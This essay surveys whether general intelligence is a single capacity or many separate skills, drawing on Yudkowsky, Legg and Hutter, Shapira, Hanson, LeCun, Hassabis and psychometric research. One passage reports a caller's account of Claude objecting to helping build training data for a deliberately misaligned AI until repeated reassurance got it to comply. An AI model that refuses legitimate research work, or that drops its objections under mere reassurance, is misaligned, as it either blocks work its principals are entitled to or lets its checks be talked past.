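# Is general intelligence one capacity or many separate skills?

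## Goal-completeness and the idea of one general capacity

Psychologists and AI researchers use the term "general intelligence" differently. In psychology, it goes back to the early twentieth century, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In AI research, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, although definitions vary. Many arguments about advanced AI treat general intelligence as a single capacity, which a machine could have in far greater quantity than any human. Critics answer that the term loosely refers to many separate abilities, so there is no single capacity to increase.

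The phrase "one general capacity" can refer to three claims. The breadth claim is that one system can handle a very wide range of tasks or goals. The common-factor claim is that abilities rise and fall together, so one number predicts much of the performance on many tasks. The common-mechanism claim is that one process produces the many abilities, so improving it improves all of them.

Hospitals can illustrate the difference between breadth, a common factor and a common mechanism. A hospital that treats hearts, bones and eyes has breadth. But the quality of its heart surgery might not predict the quality of its eye care, in which case there is no common factor. If rich cities pay for better staff in every department, hospitals with good heart surgery will also tend to have good eye care, and a city's budget will predict most of the scores. There is then a common factor but no common mechanism,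 because a new technique on the heart ward doesn't improve the eye clinic when the two share no working part. If every department depended on one diagnostic laboratory, a better laboratory would help them all, and there would be a common mechanism too.

Breadth is the easiest of these to show. A machine that pulls far ahead of people at everything, through improvements to one design, needs something close to a common mechanism. (The economist Robin Hanson rejects the picture of a single axis altogether.)

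### Two attempts at a measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2008 that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering toward outcomes that rank high in the agent's own preferences. It is measured by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached, and each halving of that share adds one bit of optimization power. If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent reaches the best one, the share is 1 in 1,024. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power 10, the agent has shown 10 bits. Reaching the fourth best shows 8 bits, because 4 in 1,024 is 1 in 256. "Efficient" means relative to the time, energy and other resources the agent used. "Cross-domain" excludes a chess program, which can optimize only in chess.

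Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave a more formal measure in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbol π stands for the agent, or strictly its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action after any history of observations and rewards. E is the set of computable environments, those a program could simulate, and each gives a total reward between 0 and 1. μ is one such environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and Υ is the agent's score. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so simple environments dominate the total.

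The difficulty is that K depends on program length, which varies with the language, and the language here is an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that for any computable policy, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum. The formula therefore gives a definite ranking of agents only after somebody has decided which worlds count as simple.

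Both measures also depend only on behaviour. A vast collection of unrelated special-purpose programs would score as well as a single mechanism that took the same actions with the same resources. So even a very high score would establish breadth and power without showing a common mechanism.

### From universal machines to goal-completeness

In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. Machines with different tables do different things, such as adding or sorting. Turing then showed that a single table can make a machine universal, meaning that it produces the same output as any other machine when given that machine's description and input. A device is Turing-complete if it can run any computation that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

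Liron Shapira, who hosts the online programme Doom Debates, built an argument on this idea in December 2023. In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* he defined a goal-complete AI as one that takes an arbitrary goal as its input and acts "to effectively steer the future toward that goal". As the universal machine can do the work of any other machine, a goal-complete AI can pursue the goal of any other AI. Laid out as premises, and with a last one that belongs to his wider case, the argument runs:

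1. Humans already pursue almost any goal better than chance.
2. One engine that takes the goal as input will displace designs for particular tasks, as general-purpose chips displaced custom circuits.
3. AI development will therefore converge on such an engine.
4. The engine's power can go far past the human level.

Shapira argues mainly from the history of chips. In 1976 the arcade game Breakout ran on a circuit board that did nothing else. A microwave oven today has a general-purpose chip that runs a program for the countdown timer. Shapira observes that a Philips Sonicare toothbrush and the guidance computer of the Apollo moon lander now have similar architectures, and that someone who understood Turing-completeness could have predicted this half a century ago. General-purpose chips spread even to products whose behaviour is far too simple to require them, because so many products turned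 out to be clumsy ways of processing information. On his account, existing tools are likewise clumsy ways of steering the future toward outcomes that people want. He compares critics who dismissed language models in 2023 for resembling their training data to someone who looks at Breakout and concludes that electronics can only compute bouncing balls.

### Can anything pursue an arbitrary goal?

The strongest objection to the definition came from Razied, a commenter on the post, who cited the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready, who published the theorem in 1997, showed that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

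To see why, suppose a world has two spots, A and B, and a goal gives each spot a value of 0 or 1. There are four possible goals: neither spot is worth 1, only A is, only B is, or both are. One searcher always tries A first, and another always tries B first. Over the four goals, each finds a 1 on its first try twice, and after two tries each has seen both spots. No other scheme can do better over the four goals, because the value at A gives no information about the value at B.

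If we remove the goal on which only B is worth 1, the A-first searcher succeeds on its first try on two of the remaining three goals, and the B-first searcher on one. The tie depended on all four goals being equally likely.

The usual answer to the theorem is therefore that real goals do not arrive at random. Another commenter argued that our world is a small subset of the possible ones. Razied correctly replied that the restriction should apply to goals rather than worlds. If every goal over the states of our own world counts equally, most goals amount to a list of exact positions for every atom in the universe, and a human trying hard to achieve one does no better than a monkey or a random number generator. Shapira thought this standard was applied unevenly, because most Turing machines print near-random tapes with 10^100 digits, which no computer on Earth could do either, and people still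 describe their laptops as Turing-complete.

That seems a fair defence of the idealisation, but it narrows "arbitrary goal" to something like "any goal of the kind people might state, in a world with regularities to exploit". Legg and Hutter's formula makes the same restriction explicit by giving simpler environments more weight. The breadth claim is still compatible with the theorem, but nobody has defined exactly which goals and environments it covers.

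Razied's second objection is stronger. An AI that tries random actions forever will eventually reach any goal that random actions can reach. If this AI isn't goal-complete, then the definition depends entirely on the word "effectively" and not on the goal being arbitrary. Shapira conceded that an agent that steers slowly or weakly enough is a degenerate case. But he argued that the term is useful because real agents fall into two clusters: humans, natural selection and probably AI within a few years in one, and other animals and narrow AI in the other. He also allowed that optimization power is hard to measure, and traced the disagreement to whether Yudkowsky's concept of it is coherent.

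He defended the first premise, that humans are goal-complete, by writing that many people in the smartest quartile can produce plans that score much better than random on a very broad range of goals. Described this way, goal-completeness looks like a matter of degree. Humans plainly do pursue an enormous variety of goals with some success, which is what the argument needs at this stage, but Turing-completeness is no evidence of this.

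### The case for simpler parts

A computer engineer in the same discussion disputed the chip analogy. He argued that general chips took over because logic gates are cheap and extremely reliable, so a product can perform many unnecessary steps and still work, whereas AI systems are unreliable. He described a tankless water heater whose designer let a microcontroller run the heating element but added a thermal fuse in case the microcontroller failed with the heat on. He expected engineers whose products control anything important to shrink a general model to a narrow one, restrict its inputs and freeze it.

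Shapira replied that general chips and custom circuits get their reliability from the same electronic components, and that software is often easier to get right than a complicated circuit. He granted that the analogy would fail if some part unique to goal-complete AI were unreliable, but he saw no reason to expect that. He also accepted exceptions, such as the purpose-built chips that mine Bitcoin.

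One of the engineer's examples supports both sides. He had worked on products that used a microcontroller instead of a Raspberry Pi, a five-dollar computer that runs Linux, because the microcontroller was simpler and more dependable. But a microcontroller is also a general-purpose chip. The market did settle on universal machines, as Shapira says, but manufacturers chose the least powerful one that would do the job.

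Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue more broadly for specialists in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that as a system spreads its finite energy over more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. AlphaFold's leap in predicting protein shapes came from design and training aimed at proteins, and they doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training on one task harms performance on another because the two compete for the same capacity. They add that even large models that look general often route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters.

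The energy argument works only if tasks have nothing in common. If learning one task reduces the energy needed to learn the next, a generalist recovers part of the energy it spends, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when they share structure. How much structure useful tasks share is an empirical question, and so is the third premise, that AI will converge on one engine. As evidence for that premise, Shapira cites GPT-4, which in 2023 gave satisfying answers to an unprecedented range of requests, and natural selection, which "recently stumbled onto" a goal-complete architecture for brains. The evolutionary evidence is weak, since Shapira himself holds that no other known organism is goal-complete to the degree that humans are. A design that evolution reached once is a poor example of convergence, though it does show that the design is possible.

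### Completeness is yes or no, power is a matter of degree

If Shapira is right about all of that, would the analogy support the last premise, that the engine can become far more powerful than people?

The analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't seem to show how far a goal-complete AI could surpass humans. A machine is either Turing-complete or not. Once it is, a faster processor gets answers sooner and more memory makes room for longer problems, but neither enlarges the set of things the machine could compute in principle. By the same logic, two agents could both be goal-complete while one managed 2 bits of optimization power on a typical goal and the other managed 40. Humans are already goal-complete under the first premise, so a goal-complete AI would only share that property with them. Chips did become millions of times faster after they became universal, but that came from smaller transistors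 and had nothing to do with universality.

Shapira hardly argues the point in the post itself but begins to in the comments, predicting that goal-complete AI will end up as a compact program that runs on a laptop, since the brain uses only 12 watts, runs at 20 cycles a second and is full of known reasoning bugs. This is a reason to think that the human level is not a physical limit, and it does not depend on Turing's work. Chess engines support it in one domain, since they play far better than any person. Whether a single system could outperform people by that much in every domain is a question about how such a system would work.

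Shapira had defended the stronger picture two months earlier in a debate with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in natural language processing. In the recording, *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Shapira described a superintelligence as "a general optimizer where I can input any goal". He offered as a model some computable version of AIXI, the idealised agent that Hutter designed to maximise expected reward over all computable environments. Pope thought this was a bad model of intelligence. He said a learning system's abilities closely follow the data it learned from. To write poetry that moves people, an AI needs data that somehow separates moving poems from dull ones, and no general engine can replace that data. Shapira asked whether the systems Pope expected by 2028 could duplicate a strawberry cell by cell. Pope answered that they probably could not, because there is little data or theory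 to learn it from.

Shapira countered by imagining an observer of Earth a million years ago who sees fish trained to swim and beavers trained to build dams, and infers that no species will ever go to the Moon. The example shows that a mind can come to do things far removed from the tasks that shaped it. It is a weaker reply to Pope than it looks, because the Apollo engineers also learned from data, in the form of centuries of recorded trial and error.

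### LeCun and Hassabis

Two of the best-known people in AI argued about this publicly in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said "there is no such thing as general intelligence" on a podcast episode of 15 December, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only appears general. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are bad at because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play at once.

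Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued, in words quoted by The Decoder, that "in the Turing Machine sense" a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are approximate Turing machines. On chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

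Goldfeder and colleagues replied two months later. They argue that finite memory, time and attention confine the brain to "a tiny sliver of possible problems" even if it is roughly Turing-complete, which they do not think is obvious. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

LeCun's side has the stronger case on the Turing machine, for a reason neither side stresses. Turing-completeness is the ability to run any program, which is different from the ability to find the program that solves a problem. A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm step by step and still have no idea which algorithm a new problem calls for. Turing-completeness is also easy to achieve. CSS, the language that sets fonts and colours on web pages, is Turing-complete, yet nobody considers a style sheet intelligent. Years earlier, the writer Venkatesh Rao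 (2021) had argued in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* that it is invalid to equate a universal machine's generality, which is relative to the clean notion of computability, with generality of "intelligence".

Hassabis's remark about the 747 is the stronger argument, because it points to real breadth, well outside anything evolution selected for. The reply about blind spots does little to answer it. Nearly all computable functions are of no use to anyone, so it matters little that humans may well fail at most of them. The target that Goldfeder and colleagues propose in place of AGI is also very broad. They want a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would score it by how fast it picks up new skills, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence. So the two sides differ less about breadth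 than their insults suggest. They still disagree about whether a single mechanism can produce that breadth. LeCun and his co-authors describe the brain as "a system of systems" and expect adaptable AI to need a diversity of models, while Hassabis speaks of a single architecture that could learn anything.

### The goal engine

By 2026 Shapira was putting his case in terms of a "goal engine". In a livestream on 22 May that year, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, he explained the idea by comparison with a car, crediting a LessWrong post, *Steering Systems*. A car's steering wheel and engine are separate parts, and a powerful engine will drive the car wherever the wheel points. He expects AI to be built the same way, with the goal in a separate module and the rest of the system working the same way whatever goal that module contains, so that anyone who can change the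 module can redirect all of the system's power.

The 2023 version of goal-completeness was mostly about breadth, the ability of an engine to accept any goal. The 2026 version depends on a claim about internal structure. It adds to the common-mechanism claim the condition that the capacity to achieve goals is cleanly separable from the choice of goals.

Shapira admitted on the livestream that the argument persuades few people, though it had persuaded him. A caller, Williawa, thought it was wrong. It sounded to him like a worry about misuse, such as terrorists swapping in a bad goal, and he expected a well-aligned superintelligence to prevent that. He thought the real danger was that training would fail to instil the right goals in the first place. Shapira granted that the goal engine might be irrelevant if one company built an aligned superintelligence first and used it to stop all rivals.

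The caller also said that, while using Anthropic's model Claude for research, he had asked it to help make training data for a deliberately misaligned AI. Claude objected that this was dangerous, and he had to keep reassuring it that the cause was good before it complied. A pure goal engine would not have objected, but a few sentences of reassurance were enough to change what Claude did.

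## The case for many separate abilities

Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research for nine years before becoming an economist, accepts that machines will eventually outdo people at nearly every mental task, but he doubts that improving any one thing would get them there.

### Betterness

Hanson thinks that "intelligence", as people apply it to machines, companies and nations, means roughly "mental betterness". In his view, an intelligent thing has a great many useful capabilities, and making it broadly smarter means improving a great many of them. In a 2011 blog post, he asked readers to imagine someone who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve her health, her looks, her work habits and then the theory itself, until she is good enough at everything to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, because better hair, better jokes and better investments have little in common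 except that we like them. He allowed for one kind of exception, in which removing a handicap improves everything at once, as when a drug that has dulled someone's mind wears off.

With what he wrote and said later, the argument runs:

1. "Intelligence" means ability at mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. A mind does these tasks by combining a great many parts, each useful for some tasks and useless for others.
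3. Theories that are both very general and very useful are rare, so people mostly have to improve the parts piecemeal.
4. Humans pulled ahead of other animals by copying and accumulating innovations, which did not take a new all-purpose engine in the brain.
5. There is therefore no single place where somebody could make a mind vastly smarter.

One commenter on the 2011 post called the comparison a straw man. He argued that nothing makes both a better cup of tea and a better car, but that a single mechanism behind all kinds of intelligent behaviour is conceivable, and somebody could improve it. He was right that the parody can't settle the matter, because whether the parts of a mind share such a mechanism is a question of fact. A doctor in 1840 might have said of "health" what Hanson says of intelligence, that it is just a word for many unrelated things going well. Germ theory then let people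 prevent dozens of apparently unrelated diseases with soap and clean water, though it did nothing for broken legs.

### Tools

Hanson expects a negative answer mostly because of the history of technology. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. He argued that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and he saw no reason for mental tools to differ. Living things and industries improve through many small changes, he said, though academic fields may reduce to a few simple principles. For example, he thought engineers with as much computing hardware as an insect has could not reproduce everything it does, because its intelligence consists largely of doing many small things reliably in messy surroundings.

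He has also compared minds to cities. New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how its parts fit together, and nobody understands the whole arrangement. We don't expect a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a city far better than all the others.

Hanson also has an explanation for why some people seem to be good at everything. If most tasks use many parts of the mind, someone who happens to have several good parts will do well on most tasks, even if the quality of each part is unrelated to the quality of the others. The common factor in test scores, which psychologists call g, would then not require a single underlying mechanism.

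Hanson's evidence from computing has held up less well. In March 2023 he told the writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools. By late 2026 the most capable AI systems are general models that people instruct in plain language to do tasks from programming to mathematics. In 2014 Hanson had written that, in his years in the field, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another. Three years later, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that came to dominate much of the work on language, images and protein structure. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The transformer is at least a candidate, though much of the improvement came from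 huge increases in computing power and data.

In the Hanania interview, Hanson also argued from economics that a fund that bought shares only in the companies with the smartest people would not beat other funds. Investors put money wherever it earns most, until an extra dollar earns about the same everywhere. This is good evidence that a little more intelligence is not an especially good buy at today's prices. It is much weaker evidence about a large increase, since no company can hire staff who are far smarter than any human.

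### Culture and copying

Hanson bases much of his case on human history. Chimpanzees learn from one another better than most animals do, he wrote in 2013, but not well enough for useful behaviour to keep accumulating. Humans crossed that threshold when they could copy reliably. A better way of making a spear could then outlive its inventor, and improvements could build up without genetic change. He explains later accelerations the same way. Farmers spread innovations along trade routes in the form of seeds and animals, and industry grew out of networks of specialists who shared what they had found.

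Shapira debated Robin Hanson in 2024 and published extracts with commentary as *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. In the debate, Hanson called culture "humanity's superpower" and pointed out that our ancestors had big brains for half a million years. He thought a brain a quarter the size of ours might have done as well if it had the particular features that culture requires. According to AI Impacts' summary of his view, he reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture.

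Culture is also central to his view of the future. In an interview for Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he calls AIs our descendants and suggests cultural evolution may be a bigger existential challenge than technology.

### Apes, Einstein and AlphaZero

During the debate, Shapira asked Hanson whether an ape could become a scientist if it grew up wearing a virtual-reality headset that perfectly simulated an enlightened ape culture. Hanson answered that a headset doesn't make an ape capable of culture, which he defined as the capacity to attend to what others do, "figure out the relevant things to copy", and copy them successfully. He said apes could have done science if they had had that capacity. Shapira objected in his commentary that an ape who copied physicists very well still wouldn't invent the theory of relativity.

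Shapira is right that copying isn't enough, because a population of perfect copyists would never find anything new. Hanson does leave room for invention, but he thinks the spread of innovations typically matters more. Culture as Hanson defines it also seems to require a fairly general ability. A child watching someone chip a flint has to work out which movements produce the sharp edge and which are only habit, and has to do the same for poisons, knots and table manners. But the ape example doesn't show that this ability is a single quantity that could keep rising. Several modest changes that together crossed a threshold would explain the gap between apes and humans equally well.

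After the debate, Shapira added the example of Albert Einstein, who produced special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915. He argued that culture is just brains "passing notes" and that the understanding happens inside one head. Einstein's example does show that individual brains matter enormously. But Einstein took the geometry for general relativity from nineteenth-century mathematicians, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and the same brain born among Ice Age hunters would have produced neither theory. Shapira himself credits Einstein with high optimization power "in the domain of theoretical physics", which a believer in separate abilities could accept.

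His third example, also from the commentary, is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Shapira suggests that in 1970 Hanson might have explained human skill at chess by the books and lessons that players share, but AlphaZero needed none of them. This reply is stronger than the other two, because a single learning procedure replaced centuries of chess culture and also mastered Go and shogi. AlphaZero did accumulate lessons over about 44 million games, but within one system, where a discovery doesn't have to spread from person to person. Shapira argues that this is a problem for Hanson's model in general, because if diffusion limits progress, an AI whose parts can share anything in under a millisecond has removed the limit.

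Chess, though, can be simulated perfectly and has a clear test of success. In 2019 Hanson recalled that people in the 1960s expected any machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, because they didn't appreciate how much tasks and their surroundings vary. AlphaZero is evidence that a machine can do without culture when it can practise millions of times and know whether it won, which isn't possible for running a company or a war.

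### A dimension or a summary?

The two men came closest to their real disagreement when Shapira introduced goal-completeness. He asked whether an AI that accepts any goal might simply get much better at turning goals into effective plans. Hanson replied, "Why isn't that just a summary of our overall capacities?" He readily agreed that there is enormous room for improvement above the human level, but he resisted dividing it into IQ and other things.

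Shapira offered transport as a parallel. Once engineers knew to improve speed and load, they soon built machines that far outperformed any animal. Hanson answered that making transport twice as good doesn't make the world economy twice as good.

The parallel supports Hanson's view more than Shapira's. Speed is a real dimension, and machines are now far faster than animals, but ships, trains and aircraft got faster through largely separate inventions. Some inventions, like the internal combustion engine, helped several kinds of vehicle, but better wings did not make trains faster. So people can measure a quantity and increase it enormously without finding one mechanism behind it.

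Brain size gives Shapira better evidence for a mechanism. Human brains grew quickly after our ancestors split from the other apes, and he thinks they stopped only because of constraints such as the width of the mother's pelvis. Simply making the brain bigger seems to have kept bringing benefits. Hanson agreed that bigger brains were valuable and that a brain eight times the size would have more capacity, but he didn't think this stood out among the ways to improve a human. He mentioned one possible explanation for the growth, that people with complicated social lives benefited from "more clever analysis" of social situations. Shapira asked why the same clever analysis couldn't be used to design a better tool.

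Hanson doesn't really answer this question in published remarks, but one possible answer is that cleverness about people is a different faculty from cleverness about tools.

### Why evolution might build specialists

From the late 1980s onward, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that the mind consists largely of mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular problems, such as choosing a mate, avoiding predators or spotting cheats. Philosophers call this view massive modularity. Cosmides and Tooby also argued that a fully general learner could not have solved these problems.

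A general-purpose learner would have no usable test of success. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but no animal can see how its behaviour affects the number of its grandchildren in time to adjust. The signs it can observe vary from problem to problem, so sweetness, which helps it choose fruit, is no help in choosing allies.

A general-purpose mechanism would also have too many possibilities to search. An animal with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible sequences, and checking a billion of them every second would take about three thousand years. A mechanism built for finding food avoids most of this search because it has built-in assumptions about what food is like and where it tends to be.

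The argument is related to the no-free-lunch theorem and, like it, rules out only a learner that assumes nothing. Evolution could have supplied a few specialised signals, such as hunger, pain and the pleasure of approval, and a single general procedure for learning what causes them. Broad assumptions, such as that causes usually come shortly before their effects, would also eliminate most of the possibilities without limiting the learner to one kind of problem.

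### Cards, beer and cassava

The best-known evidence for a specialised mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people pick A and 4, or just A. In early experiments that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird tallied in 1970, 5 of 128 people got it right.

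In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version of the Wason selection task that was about drinking. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards showed a beer, a Coke, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Of the 40 students, 29 correctly chose to turn over the beer and the 16-year-old, although none of the 40 solved the abstract version.

In 1989, Cosmides tested whether people do well on the drinking-age rule just because they know about bars. She used a rule that nobody could have met before: if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. When the accompanying story described cassava as a privilege of married men, who wore the tattoos, 75% of participants made the right choice. When the rule only described local habits in the story, 21% did.

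She then reversed the rule: if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava. The correct way to test this rule is to check the tattooed men and the men who aren't eating cassava. But 67% of the people who read the story about privilege checked the men without tattoos and the men eating cassava. They were looking for cheats, which is the wrong way to test the rule. Only 4% made those choices when the story was neutral.

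These results make it hard to believe that people solve the puzzles with one all-purpose logical faculty, but they are weaker evidence for a mechanism that evolved to catch cheats. In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak gave people a problem based on a bare permission rule, that anyone who takes "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P". About 61% solved it, compared with 19% for an ordinary card problem, although the rule included no benefit that a cheat might steal. A general understanding of permissions, which is broader than cheat detection, could explain that result.

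The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did much to make "module" a technical term, raised two further difficulties in 2000. He argued that the puzzles differ in their logic as well as their subject. People in the card version must work out whether a rule is true, while people in the beer version take the rule as given and check who is obeying it. The second task may be easier whatever the topic. Fodor also asked what would switch on a cheat detector. Any mechanism that recognises when a situation involves an exchange must process situations of every kind, so it can't be as specialised as the detector.

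A brain-damaged patient known as R.M. provides some evidence for the modular view against the objection from logic. Valerie Stone, Cosmides, Tooby and colleagues reported in 2002 that he solved 70% of problems about taking precautions but only 39% of those about social exchange, though both kinds had the same logical form. Evidently, brain damage can impair one of these abilities more than the other. However, R.M. is only one patient, his damage was extensive, and a part of the brain that specialises in a task need not have evolved for it.

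Literate adults have a small region on the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and most people's ancestors were illiterate until recently, so evolution can't have built this region for reading. It develops through learning. Artificial neural networks likewise develop specialised internal parts when engineers train them with a single general procedure. A mind could therefore have many specialised parts that all came from one way of learning. Improving that way of learning might then improve many abilities together. Massive modularity doesn't refute this version of the common-mechanism claim.

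In 2010, Tooby had a chance to discuss this with defenders of general AI on a Singularity Summit panel called "Narrow and General Intelligence", alongside Yudkowsky, Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The written record is too limited to establish how far they agreed.

### Many dimensions

In a 2017 essay, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a simpler objection that doesn't depend on a theory of the brain. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember the locations of thousands of buried nuts, which most people couldn't do.

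*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* answers this case with a parody, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". Some machines are plainly larger than people, but the parody's argument is that nobody can say what it would mean for a machine to be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume, and people vary in all of them.

A small example shows what the joke gets right. Suppose one mind scores 3 in mathematics and 5 in persuasion, and another scores 5 and 3. Which is smarter depends on how much weight we give each subject. A third mind that scores 9 in both is smarter than either, whatever the weights. We can therefore speak of an AI that exceeds people across the board without assuming a single scale of intelligence. Kelly's objection fails against that idea, but Hanson's does not, because he never denied that such minds are possible. He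 asked whether one improvement could produce both 9s, or whether mathematics and persuasion would each need their own.

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, complained in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that people define artificial general intelligence either circularly, as being smarter than humans in every way, or mystically, as a power to solve any problem. Aaronson suggested imagining instead an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster. This example is hard to answer by appealing to modularity, because speed doesn't depend on how a mind is organised. A digital mind's separate modules could all run on the same chips, so faster chips would speed up every module even if the modules shared no method of thinking. Faster chips would not supply missing knowledge, though, and a fast mind would still have to wait for slow experiments.

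The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts the idea of general intelligence but rejects the idea that it falls on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI has an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, so even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to us. Such failures don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and an excellent score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities. This seems right, but it makes general intelligence harder to test, since no single success or failure is strong evidence for either side and somebody has to choose a wide enough range of tasks.

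## What tests show in people, animals and AI systems

Spearman's observation that scores on different mental tests are linked has held up for more than a century. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed data from over 400 studies, some by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that he found positive correlations in every one. When people with a wide range of ability take a varied set of tests, the general factor, g, typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in their scores.

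To see what 40% means, suppose every pair of tests has the same correlation r, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Statisticians look for the single weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible, called the first principal component. With k tests, its share of the variation is:

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

Ten tests with a correlation of one third between each pair give a share of 4/10, or 40%. Ten unrelated tests would still give 10%, and five unrelated tests would give 20%, so a large share is less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

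The general factor isn't specific to one set of tests. Deary and colleagues note that when the same people take two different sets, the two g factors correlate highly. Scores at age 11 also correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. But the researchers say the cause of the correlations is still unknown.

### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if nothing in the mind is general. Suppose there are six independent mental elements, and a coin toss decides whether a person has each one. Test A uses elements 1, 2, 3 and 4, test B uses 3, 4, 5 and 6, and test C uses 1, 2, 5 and 6. A person's score on each test is the number of elements they have from that test.

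Any two of these tests share two of their four elements, so their scores correlate at 0.5. By the formula above, one factor then accounts for two thirds of the variation, (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, even though no element contributes to all three tests. A drug that gave everyone element 1 would raise scores on A and C but not B.

Thomson's theory is a more exact version of Hanson's suggestion that people seem good at everything because they happen to have several good parts. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, intelligence researchers have largely ignored the theory, but it is hard to dismiss because nobody seems able to build a test that uses only one ability.

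In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 came back about a year and a half later. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single g behind both, though two rounds of testing can't establish what caused what. Mutualism would complicate the arguments of both sides in the debate about AI, because improving one ability would gradually improve others even without a common mechanism.

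This evidence does not support the best-known theory of separate abilities, which the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner proposed in 1983. He argued that people have several distinct intelligences, including linguistic, logical, spatial, musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. In 2006, Beth Visser and colleagues tested 200 adults on eight such intelligences. Most of the clearly mental ones depended substantially on g, while bodily skill was more independent of it.

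### Brains and other animals

If g came from one mechanism, brain damage in the right place might reveal it. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) tested 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Each person was given twelve puzzles and had to find the missing piece of an abstract pattern in each. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, which was not a significant difference. Patients with left frontal damage solved 7.7, and those with right frontal damage solved 6.5.

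Some neuroscientists had located this kind of reasoning in the "multiple-demand network", a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions. Cipolotti and colleagues found that damage to the network made no significant difference, although only 23 of the patients with brain scans had an undamaged network.

*General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less localised result from scans of 38,824 people, in which g had small associations with connections throughout the brain. Both studies can be right. A broken fuel pump will stop a car, but differences in speed among working cars come from many parts. Cipolotti and colleagues also used one kind of puzzle, whereas Buchanan and colleagues estimated g from several tests. Neither study found a single process that would improve every ability if it were strengthened.

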